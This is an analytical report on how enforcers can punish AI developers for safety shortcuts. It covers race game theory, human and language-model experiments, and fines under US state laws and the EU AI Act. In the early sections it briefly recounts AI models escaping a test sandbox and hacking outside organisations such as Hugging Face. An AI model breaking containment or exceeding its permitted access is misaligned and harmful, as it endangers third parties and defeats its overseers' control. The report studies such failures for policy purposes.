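# Punishing Unsafe AI Development When the Enforcer Shares the Developer's Commercial Interests

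## Safety shortcuts, sanctions and enforcers with a stake

Companies that develop advanced AI systems spend time and money on safety. They test models before release, keep experimental models off the open internet, and monitor models while they run. This work is slow, so a developer that skips some of it can reach the market ahead of a more careful rival. A sanction, meaning any penalty that someone imposes on the developer for skipping the work, should cancel that advantage. But those who could impose the penalty often benefit when the developer does well. A state collects taxes from the developer, for example, and an auditor may depend on its fees. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Since the summer of 2026, there have also been real cases to study.

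### What counts as a shortcut

A developer takes a safety shortcut when it skips or weakens safety work to develop or release an AI system sooner or more cheaply. The simplest shortcut is to test less before release. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will sell products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

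Weak isolation of test systems is harder to see from outside. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have no route to the outside world. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards and reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

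The same incident also involved missing monitoring. A security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several such signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a working check but wasn't using it on the experimental models. Other companies have probably done the same. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that AI companies have left internal safeguards undeployed many times.

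A safeguard can fail without the developer having taken a shortcut. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack have to let it try, which gives them a technical reason to remove some protections. The developer takes a shortcut if, to save time or money, it also leaves out the stronger containment and closer monitoring that such a test needs. Outsiders can rarely prove that motive, but a law can be written so that they don't have to. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models), a large developer is liable if it fails to report an incident or to follow its own published safety framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the section does not mention motive.

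### The four steps of a sanction

A sanction works only if four things happen in order:

1. Someone discovers the shortcut and can prove it.
2. Someone with the power to act decides to use it.
3. That person or body imposes a penalty.
4. Developers change what they do, including the ones who escaped punishment.

Detection already fails often. AI companies have disclosed break-outs by their systems weeks or months afterwards, and some only after independent researchers found them, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Nobody outside the companies knows how many shortcuts never led to an incident.

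An enforcer that decides to act may lack the legal power to do so. Some legal experts hold that the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a careless test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies may well contest that reading in court. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the Act's scope as an open question. If the official is right, the Commission can punish a company for isolating a model poorly only after the isolation has failed.

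The penalty can be too small to deter the developer. California's statute caps it at one million dollars per violation, however much the developer earned from the shortcut.

Even a large penalty can change a developer's behaviour in the wrong way. A developer fined for an unreported incident might report the next one, or might look less hard for incidents. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026. His resignation essay, quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, argued for looking deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the culture of the companies. Thezvi comments that people determined to game a rule will manage it, whatever the rule. Penalties can also make developers too cautious. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises models in which a sanction on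 all risk-taking suppresses dangerous shortcuts but also fast development that would have benefited society, which the modellers call over-regulation.

### Who can punish a developer in late 2026

Here, an enforcer is anyone who can both detect a shortcut and impose a sanction for it. Some candidates can do only one of these.

In the United States, the main public enforcers are state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states. Only California's attorney general can collect penalties under the state's frontier AI law, and he has also used older consumer-protection and nuisance law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. New York's equivalent law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026).

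The European Commission's AI Office gained wider powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence. The office can first demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. If it then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order changes and, in the extreme case, take the model off the EU market. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

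The office used the mildest of these powers first, sending formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. To help with detection, the office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, both described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

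Auditors, outside specialists who check a developer's work, can find a shortcut and refuse to approve it, but someone else usually has to impose the fine. An early draft of California's law would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed this requirement before the law passed, so the law leaves audits voluntary.

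Companies can also police one another. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on internal controls and outside audits. A standards body could in principle expel or shame a member, but neither arrangement has yet led to any punishment.

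### Why an enforcer may hold back

An enforcer that does nothing may simply lack money or skill. In May 2026, Christoph called the AI Office significantly under-resourced because the unit for the riskiest models was small and few independent experts could evaluate such models. He cited a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission has since added 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). More money and training would largely fix this kind of inaction.

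Other enforcers have the means to punish a developer but would bear the cost while others benefit. An attorney general who sues a developer pays for years of lawyers' time. If the case makes testing safer, everyone with a computer on the internet gains, including residents of states that spent nothing. Each enforcer would therefore prefer that another go first. The remedy in this case is to refund the cost or reward whoever acts.

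The remaining reason is the enforcer's stake, meaning the share of the developer's gains and losses that the enforcer bears. If that share is one tenth, a $50 million fine costs the enforcer $5 million, on top of any legal bills. A larger budget does not remove this loss. If the enforcer had all the staff it needed and were refunded every expense of the case, the other two reasons would no longer apply, so if it would still rather let the developer off, it has a stake.

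The most familiar stake is a fee. An auditor chosen and paid by its client loses income if a harsh report drives that client away. Control over the reviewer's work can matter even when no money is involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse the Hugging Face attack but to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the alert of 27 June. OpenAI disclosed the alert in its own report, but the outside reviewers were not asked to judge how the company had handled it.

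An enforcer also has a stake if its income rises with the use of AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators that receive funding only when people adopt AI systems. A licensing body that charges per approved product would be in this position, as would a private audit firm whose market grows with the industry. Alalawi and colleagues warn that governments may delegate enforcement to such firms, which have their own profit goals.

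A rival developer has a more awkward stake, because it can either gain or lose when a competitor is punished. It may win customers if the competitor has to suspend a product, but it may lose if the scandal frightens investors away from the whole industry or if the new standard rules out its own practices. That last risk is realistic, since McNeil reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models, too, had hacked into three organisations during tests.

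Governments that enforce AI rules also want growth and national advantage. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The EU polices AI companies while trying to catch up with the United States and China. Such a stake gives an enforcer more to lose by acting, but it has not stopped California or the EU from acting so far.

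A stake differs from a bribe, which buys a particular decision secretly and illegally. A stake is usually legal and visible, and it needs no agreement between the parties, since a finance ministry already knows where its tax revenue comes from. Capture is a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, so it refers to conduct over time, while a stake is an incentive. A stake can lead to capture, but a regulator can resist its stake, and one without any stake can drift into capture because it relies on the industry for information. Friendly relations alone prove little. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, recalls the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", but the office had no legal power to act otherwise at the time.

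### Payoff tables, equilibria and imitation

Much of the research on these questions uses payoff tables, which list every combination of choices the parties can make and what each party gains or loses from it. The table below follows the structure of Alalawi and colleagues' game, with invented numbers. In it, customers have already adopted the AI system. The developer earns 10 from sales, safe work costs it 2, and a sanction costs it 5. The regulator receives 4 because people use AI. It spends 1 on rules and monitoring if it enforces, and 1 more whenever it punishes.

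| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | developer 8, regulator 3 | developer 8, regulator 4 |
| Developer takes the shortcut | developer 5, regulator 2 | developer 10, regulator 4 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Only the bottom right cell qualifies. If the regulator enforced, the developer would choose safe work, since 8 is more than 5. But the regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the developer does, so the developer takes the shortcut and gets 10. A tougher sanction does not help, because raising it from 5 to 500 changes only the developer's payoff in the bottom left cell. When the developer takes the shortcut, the regulator still gets 2 from enforcing and 4 from not enforcing.

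Alalawi and colleagues prove this in general form. Write *c* for the regulator's cost of making rules and monitoring, *v* for its extra cost of punishing, *x* for the share of users who adopt AI and *y* for the share of developers who work safely. A regulator that enforces then earns, compared with one that does not,

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*,

which is negative whatever the values of *x* and *y*. The size of the sanction does not appear in the expression.

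In this basic version, the regulator holds back because its enforcement costs are not refunded and it receives an income of 4 whether or not it enforces. Giving it a one-tenth stake in the developer's result strengthens its reason to hold back. When the developer takes a shortcut, the regulator now gets 2.5 for enforcing and 5 for looking away, a gap of 2.5 instead of 2. A sanction of 500 would deter the developer more, but it widens the gap to 52 and so makes the regulator less willing to impose it.

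Income from adoption can also work in the public's favour. Alalawi and colleagues consider users who know each regulator's record and refuse any AI system under a lax one. Without the extra one-tenth stake, a regulator that does not enforce then earns 0 instead of 4, so it earns more by enforcing, and safe development with enforcement becomes an equilibrium. This requires users to know which regulators do their job, which is a demanding assumption.

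Evolutionary game theory does not assume, as classical game theory does, that everyone works out the best choice with full information. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain contests between animals, in which animals whose strategies earn higher payoffs leave more offspring. When the theory is applied to companies and regulators, imitation replaces reproduction, and those who do badly copy those who do better.

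In Alalawi and colleagues' version, one party at a time compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the peer's advantage and β measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. The probability is 50 percent when β = 0, whatever the payoffs, and about 88 percent when β = 1 and the peer's advantage is 2. Parties also occasionally try another strategy at random. The modellers then calculate the share of time the population spends in each state, such as the one in which every developer takes shortcuts and no regulator enforces.

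It is more realistic to assume that managers imitate others than that they calculate perfectly, but this assumption suits large populations better than frontier AI. Only a handful of companies compete at the top, and the EU has no second AI Office whose success the first could copy. The models are therefore better at showing the direction of an incentive's effect than at predicting what a particular regulator will do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists how companies, users and regulators adapt to one another as an open question.

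## What a developer gains by cutting corners in a race

The payoff table in the previous section included only the money a shortcut saves. In a race, the larger gain is time, because whoever finishes first can take most of the market. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled such a race in *To regulate or not*, and two experiments from 2026 had people and language models play the developers.

### The rules of the race

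Two developers must each complete *W* steps of development to reach a large goal, such as an AI system that dominates its market. In every round, each chooses safe or unsafe work. Safe work costs *c* and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe work is free and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. A developer that always works safely therefore needs *W* rounds to finish, while one that always works unsafely needs only *W*/*s*.

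In each round of the race, the two developers earn a total of *b* from the AI products they already sell, divided in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*, which is much larger than *b*, and developers who finish together split it. An unsafe winner has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster, in which case it loses everything, including the prize.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, give the payoffs for a single round in their simplest form:

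| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Developer works unsafely | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

Two safe developers move equally fast, so each receives half of the income *b* and pays the safety cost *c*. If only one is unsafe, it moves *s* times as fast as the other. It gets *s*/(*s* + 1) of the income and pays nothing for safety, while the safe developer gets 1/(*s* + 1) and still pays *c*. Two unsafe developers split the income equally, and neither pays for safety. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Leaving disasters aside, unsafe work earns more in every round, whatever the rival does.

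The prize is added to these amounts. Suppose the race is 100 steps long and the prize is 10,000. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize after about 67 rounds, or 150 per round. Two unsafe developers get 75 per round each. All of an unsafe developer's earnings are multiplied by 1 − *p*, the chance that no disaster happens. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round at three levels of risk.

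| Own work / rival's work | Formula | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | *B*/(2*W*) + 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe / unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe / safe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe / unsafe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + 2) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

### Three zones of risk

Two thresholds follow from these formulas if one ignores the small round incomes. One of them marks the risk above which the developers would be better off if both worked safely. This is the case when *B*/(2*W*) is more than (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to

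*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The other threshold concerns what developers will actually do if they imitate whoever earns more. Han and colleagues ask which kind of work earns more for a developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. Safe work wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe work wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, so it collects three times as much, and does so *s* times as fast. Safe work therefore spreads only if (1 − *p*) × 3*s* is less than 1, or

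*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is above 0.78, developers tend to choose safety without outside pressure. When it is below 0.33, they cut corners and on average earn more than if both had worked safely.

The dilemma zone is the range of risk between 0.33 and 0.78. At a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 30.8 each. But a developer with a safe rival can raise its payoff from 51 to 61 by switching to unsafe work, and one with an unsafe rival can raise it from 0.6 to 30.8. Both therefore choose unsafe work and earn 30.8, although each knows that 51 was possible.

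Above a risk of 0.78, an industry where unsafe work is already the norm could stay that way for a while. Even at a risk of 0.9, a developer that is certain its rival works unsafely earns 7.7 by doing the same and 0.6 by staying safe. In the upper part of the dilemma zone, from a risk of about 0.67, no developer gains by being the only one to abandon safe work. Once a sanction has got every developer to work safely, it might therefore be needed less often.

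A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds, to 0.67 and 0.89 if unsafe work is three times as fast. More competitors raise only the upper one. With five developers and *s* = 1.5, it rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and wins. Very few technologies carry a 94 percent risk of ruining the company that builds them, so in the model, five competing developers would rarely choose safety without outside pressure.

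### Where a sanction helps and where it backfires

In the high-risk zone, a sanction is mostly unnecessary because developers already prefer to work safely. In the dilemma zone, a sanction can make all developers better off. At a risk of 0.6, an expected penalty of slightly more than 10 per round removes the gain from cutting corners while a rival works safely. If both developers work safely as a result, each earns 51 instead of 30.8.

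In the low-risk zone, the same sanction does harm through over-regulation. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, but only 51 if a regulator forces them to work safely. Han and colleagues found the same pattern across all three zones in simulations where safe developers could slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. The sanctions changed nothing at high risk and reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone. At low risk, sanctions that slowed the rival a lot and the safe developer only a little also suppressed risk-taking that would have been beneficial.

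The argument about over-regulation depends on averaging payoffs per round, which gives a developer credit for finishing early. Over the whole race at a risk of 0.2, two safe developers earn about 5,100 each and two unsafe ones about 4,100 each. The unsafe pair comes out ahead per round only because it needs 67 rounds instead of 100. Finishing sooner is a real advantage if the developers can use the saved time for something equally profitable, or if the public badly needs the product. Otherwise the low-risk zone is much smaller than the formula gives. The payoffs also measure only the developers' welfare, not that of customers or bystanders.

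The original model already contains a weak sanction. A developer loses its income for any round in which someone discovers its unsafe work. In a short race, this does not change either threshold. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 152.4 per round, of which 150 is its share of the prize, so even certain detection would reduce its income by only 2.4. Han and colleagues also extend the loss of income for many rounds after detection, with the same result. A penalty that removes current revenue but not the developer's lead hardly matters to a company that expects to win the market.

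### Short races, long races and copying

All the numbers so far are for a short race, in which the prize is worth far more per round than current sales. If the same prize of 10,000 is a million steps away, it adds only 0.01 per round, and developers care about the income of 4 that they share now. Speed then matters little, and detection becomes a serious threat because current income is nearly all a developer has to lose.

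In long races, developers can instead be too cautious for their own good. Without any detection, two developers in a long race would earn more by working unsafely as long as the risk is below 0.5. But once the risk exceeds 0.25, unsafe work tends to lose out to a more careful strategy, which starts safely and then copies the rival's last move. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5. This advice is again based only on the developers' own payoffs.

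In game theory, a player using tit-for-tat copies the other side's last move. This strategy supports cooperation in many repeated games because a player who cheats is punished in the next round. In a short race, the punishment comes too late. The copier works safely in the first round and moves one step, while its unsafe rival moves 1.5. From the second round on, both work unsafely at the same speed, so the rival keeps its half-step lead and takes the whole prize. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, the copier's retaliation in the example above reduces the rival's earnings only from 152.4 to 152.0 per round, which is too small a loss to deter the rival from cutting corners.

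The strategy succeeds in long races partly because of an odd rule that a disaster can ruin only a winner. A copier that works unsafely but stays half a step behind therefore saves the cost of safety and faces no risk. In reality, a company in second place can also have an accident.

Frontier AI companies are probably somewhere between these extremes. They earn money from every model they release, but some of their leaders and investors expect a decisive lead to be worth much more. A developer's choice depends on how close it believes the prize is, so a company convinced that the finish is near will behave as if the race were short even if it isn't.

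### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the game on people. They recruited 471 participants on the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other person. Safe work moved the company one step and unsafe work moved it 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, as in the example above. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

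Only winners could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds they had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Because total payoffs counted and unsafe work did not shorten the race, two safe players did better than two unsafe ones at any maximum above about 13 percent.

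Participants still chose unsafe work most of the time, averaging 64.0 percent of choices in the 10 percent risk group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60, but they did not. The researchers had also predicted that participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would affect how often they played unsafely, but it had no detectable effect. The 10 percent group did play unsafely more often than the other two, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

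The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions made from the second round on was that players responded to their opponents. The odds that a player chose unsafe work were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round.

The effect in the title, that players who are behind take more risks, is much less certain. When both players had worked safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's choice in the first round. Among players who had just worked unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimate goes the other way, with those in the lead somewhat more likely to work unsafely again. The data are consistent with the effect, but confirming it would take a new experiment designed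 to test it.

The weak response to risk is more troubling for anyone who wants to deter shortcuts. When players strongly imitate successful strategies, the theoretical model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, and almost none at 90 percent. The participants hardly changed their behaviour between 60 and 90 percent. If managers reacted the same way, a somewhat higher chance of losing everything would deter fewer of them than the model predicts. The experiment can't show whether they would, since its participants were playing for a few pounds and had no lawyers, shareholders or risk department.

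### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each play the same two-player game against itself. They compared the first five rounds of 60 records per model with 340 records from the human experiment. In these rounds, people chose unsafe work 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average.

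The larger difference was that people's play varied more than the models'. A clustering program sorted the records into eleven typical courses of play. People's records appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5 also came closer than people did to the sharp switch in the theory. Nearly all of its choices were unsafe at low risk, and almost none were at high risk.

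These policies depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers varied how willing the company's executive was to take risks, and among the models tested this way, the boldest description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one. They also tested how well a small older model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven newer models may well do better, but a model's choices are weak evidence of strategy unless someone has checked that it can follow the game. A regulator should be wary of using such simulations to predict how companies would respond to a new penalty.

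### Unknown risk, unequal firms and harm to outsiders

The advice to punish only in the dilemma zone assumes that someone knows the risk, but nobody knows the risk of AI systems precisely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4. Uncertainty alone matters less than one might expect, because the expected payoff from unsafe work depends on the average risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the average is 0.4, and two unsafe developers can expect 46.2 each, which is less than the 51 each would get from safe work.

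Disagreement about the risk is more dangerous. The developer with the most optimistic estimate has the strongest reason to cut corners, and one such developer can pressure the rest. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, because sanctions can backfire when the risk is low. In their simulations, rewarding safe developers by speeding them up did not suppress useful risk-taking. They prefer sanctions once the risk is clearly high.

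Real developers also differ in speed, money and position. In the 100-step race, a developer more than 33 steps ahead wins even if it works safely to the end and its rival does not. That leader has little reason to cut corners, while a developer slightly behind its rival may see no other way to win. A single threshold for the whole industry doesn't account for this difference, and an enforcer that watches only the market leader may miss the company with more reason to cut corners.

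The assumption that matters most for sanctions is that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that outsiders can suffer the harm. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of the safe rival's earnings, and in short races both thresholds stayed the same. This test is mild because a safe developer that has lost the race has only 0.6 per round left to lose. The test also does not cover harm to people outside the race.

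A small extension of the formulas does. Suppose that, with the same probability *p*, outsiders suffer a loss worth *k* times the prize. The developers do not feel this loss, so their behaviour stays the same, and they still take shortcuts up to a risk of 0.78. But society as a whole now prefers safe work as soon as

*p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *k*).

When *s* = 1.5 and the harm to outsiders equals the prize, this threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.17. If the harm is ten times the prize, the threshold falls to 0.03. Nearly all of the low-risk zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone, and sanctions that looked like over-regulation become useful. Outsiders can also gain from AI products, which offsets some of the harm. But the threshold stays well below 0.33 unless they gain far more than they could lose.

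The model's explanation of why developers are tempted to cut corners still holds after this change. Developers still benefit from the speed they gain, tit-for-tat is still useless in a short race, and more competitors still make matters worse. But the claim that sanctions do harm whenever the risk is below one third no longer holds, because it is true only if the developers bear all the damage themselves.

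## How large a penalty must be and what form it can take

In the race model, a developer cuts corners because the lead is worth more to it than avoiding the risk. A penalty changes that choice only if the developer's expected loss from the penalty exceeds its gain from the shortcut. The economist Gary Becker worked out this basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which analyzes how much a society should spend on catching and punishing offenders.

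### The deterrence condition

Write *G* for the developer's gain from the shortcut, *F* for the penalty and *d* for the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the shortcut and proves it. A developer that cares only about its average profit will refrain if

*dF* > *G*.

Suppose a shortcut is worth $100 million to a developer. If enforcers catch one such shortcut in five, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it, or $2 billion if they catch one in twenty. The developer acts on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, so an enforcer that checks often but secretly may deter very little.

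In a race, *G* includes the value of arriving first. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models drug companies that can skip safety work to launch before a rival. In the model, cutting corners is more profitable than complying, whatever the rival does, as long as the fine is smaller than the cost of compliance plus the loss a careful company suffers by launching second. A regulator that considered only the cost of the skipped tests would set the fine too low.

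Taken alone, the condition favours rare checks and enormous fines, because inspectors cost money and raising the fine set in law does not. Legislators have nevertheless chosen much smaller fines.

### Penalties in current law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its penalties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the attorney general can punish these developers for failing to publish or submit a required document, making false statements about catastrophic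 risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, or breaching their own safety frameworks.

The maximum of $1 million applies per violation, but the statute does not define a single violation. A court may have to decide whether a month without monitoring counts once or thirty times. To reach a total of $2 billion, the attorney general would have to prove 2,000 violations. Because the developer writes its own framework, it can reduce its exposure under the rule on frameworks by promising less, although it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

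Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The National Law Review reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that the duties to follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The grounds for a penalty are the same as in California, plus failing to have the audit done. New York's RAISE Act has the same maximums and effective date, and in all three states the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

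Earlier versions of both laws set higher maximums. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a reduction from $10 million among the changes to SB 53. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final law lowered the fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier bill that capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. A percentage limit grows with the project, while a fixed sum matters less as the industry expands.

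The EU's limit on fines also grows with the company. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

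ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same maximum fine for a provider that withholds documents, supplies misleading information or fails to give the Commission access to its model. If the fine for refusing to hand over evidence were small, a developer could pay it to hide a shortcut that would draw a larger one.

### What these amounts would deter

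The following example compares the maximums for one large company. It rests on several assumptions:

- The company's annual revenue is $70 billion. Axios reported roughly this figure for OpenAI in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.
- The detection probability is 0.2. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one.
- The enforcer proves one violation and imposes the maximum fine.
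- The company keeps whatever it gained from the shortcut and has no other costs from being caught.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to earn it | Deters shortcuts worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 7.5 minutes | $200,000 |
| Illinois and New York, first violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes | $200,000 |
| Illinois and New York, later violations | $3 million | 22.5 minutes | $600,000 |
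| EU, Article 101 | $2.1 billion | 11 days | $420 million |

The EU figure is probably too high for a company that is growing fast, because Article 101 bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If revenue had tripled since then, the maximum fine would be $700 million and would deter only shortcuts worth less than $140 million.

Even $420 million may be less than a shortcut is worth in a race. If releasing a model early raised the company's revenue by 10 percent for one month, it would gain about $580 million before costs. The full 3 percent fine would deter this only if the company expected at least a 28 percent chance of being caught.

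The state fines are too small to deter a valuable shortcut by themselves at any realistic detection rate. Companies may still comply because a public finding against them could drive away customers or investors. Polyak and Zdyrski model this as a separate public penalty, citing earlier research on shareholders' losses from drug recalls. How much AI companies would lose is unknown, but it probably depends on whether customers could easily switch to a competitor with a better record.

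### How weak penalties and rules can backfire

A fine that is too small to deter can do more harm than no fine. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and now saw the fine as the price of a service.

Some of the new AI penalties invite the same attitude. Illinois and New York forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming the company's owners and contacts. Although the rule is worded as a ban, the specific penalty for ignoring it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and a company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every half second.

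Breaking Illinois's audit requirement could also cost a developer less than complying with it. Suppose a yearly audit costs a hypothetical $2 million. A developer that skips it pays at most $1 million for a first violation, so it saves money even if the attorney general is certain to notice. Skipping the next audit would cost more than doing it if the attorney general seeks the higher maximum of $3 million.

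Polyak and Zdyrski studied fifteen drug companies from a list of the most heavily penalised in the industry. They compared the penalties each company paid to US federal and state authorities between 1991 and 2021 with its 2019 revenue. They sorted the companies into three groups by research spending, and the median company's total penalties ranged from roughly 4 to 14 percent of that revenue, depending on the group. These fines were clearly affordable, but the comparison can't show that companies planned for them, because it leaves out what the violations earned and how many went unnoticed.

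A weak rule can also lower safety by changing who does the safety work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer first sets the model's level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises with the final level of safety.

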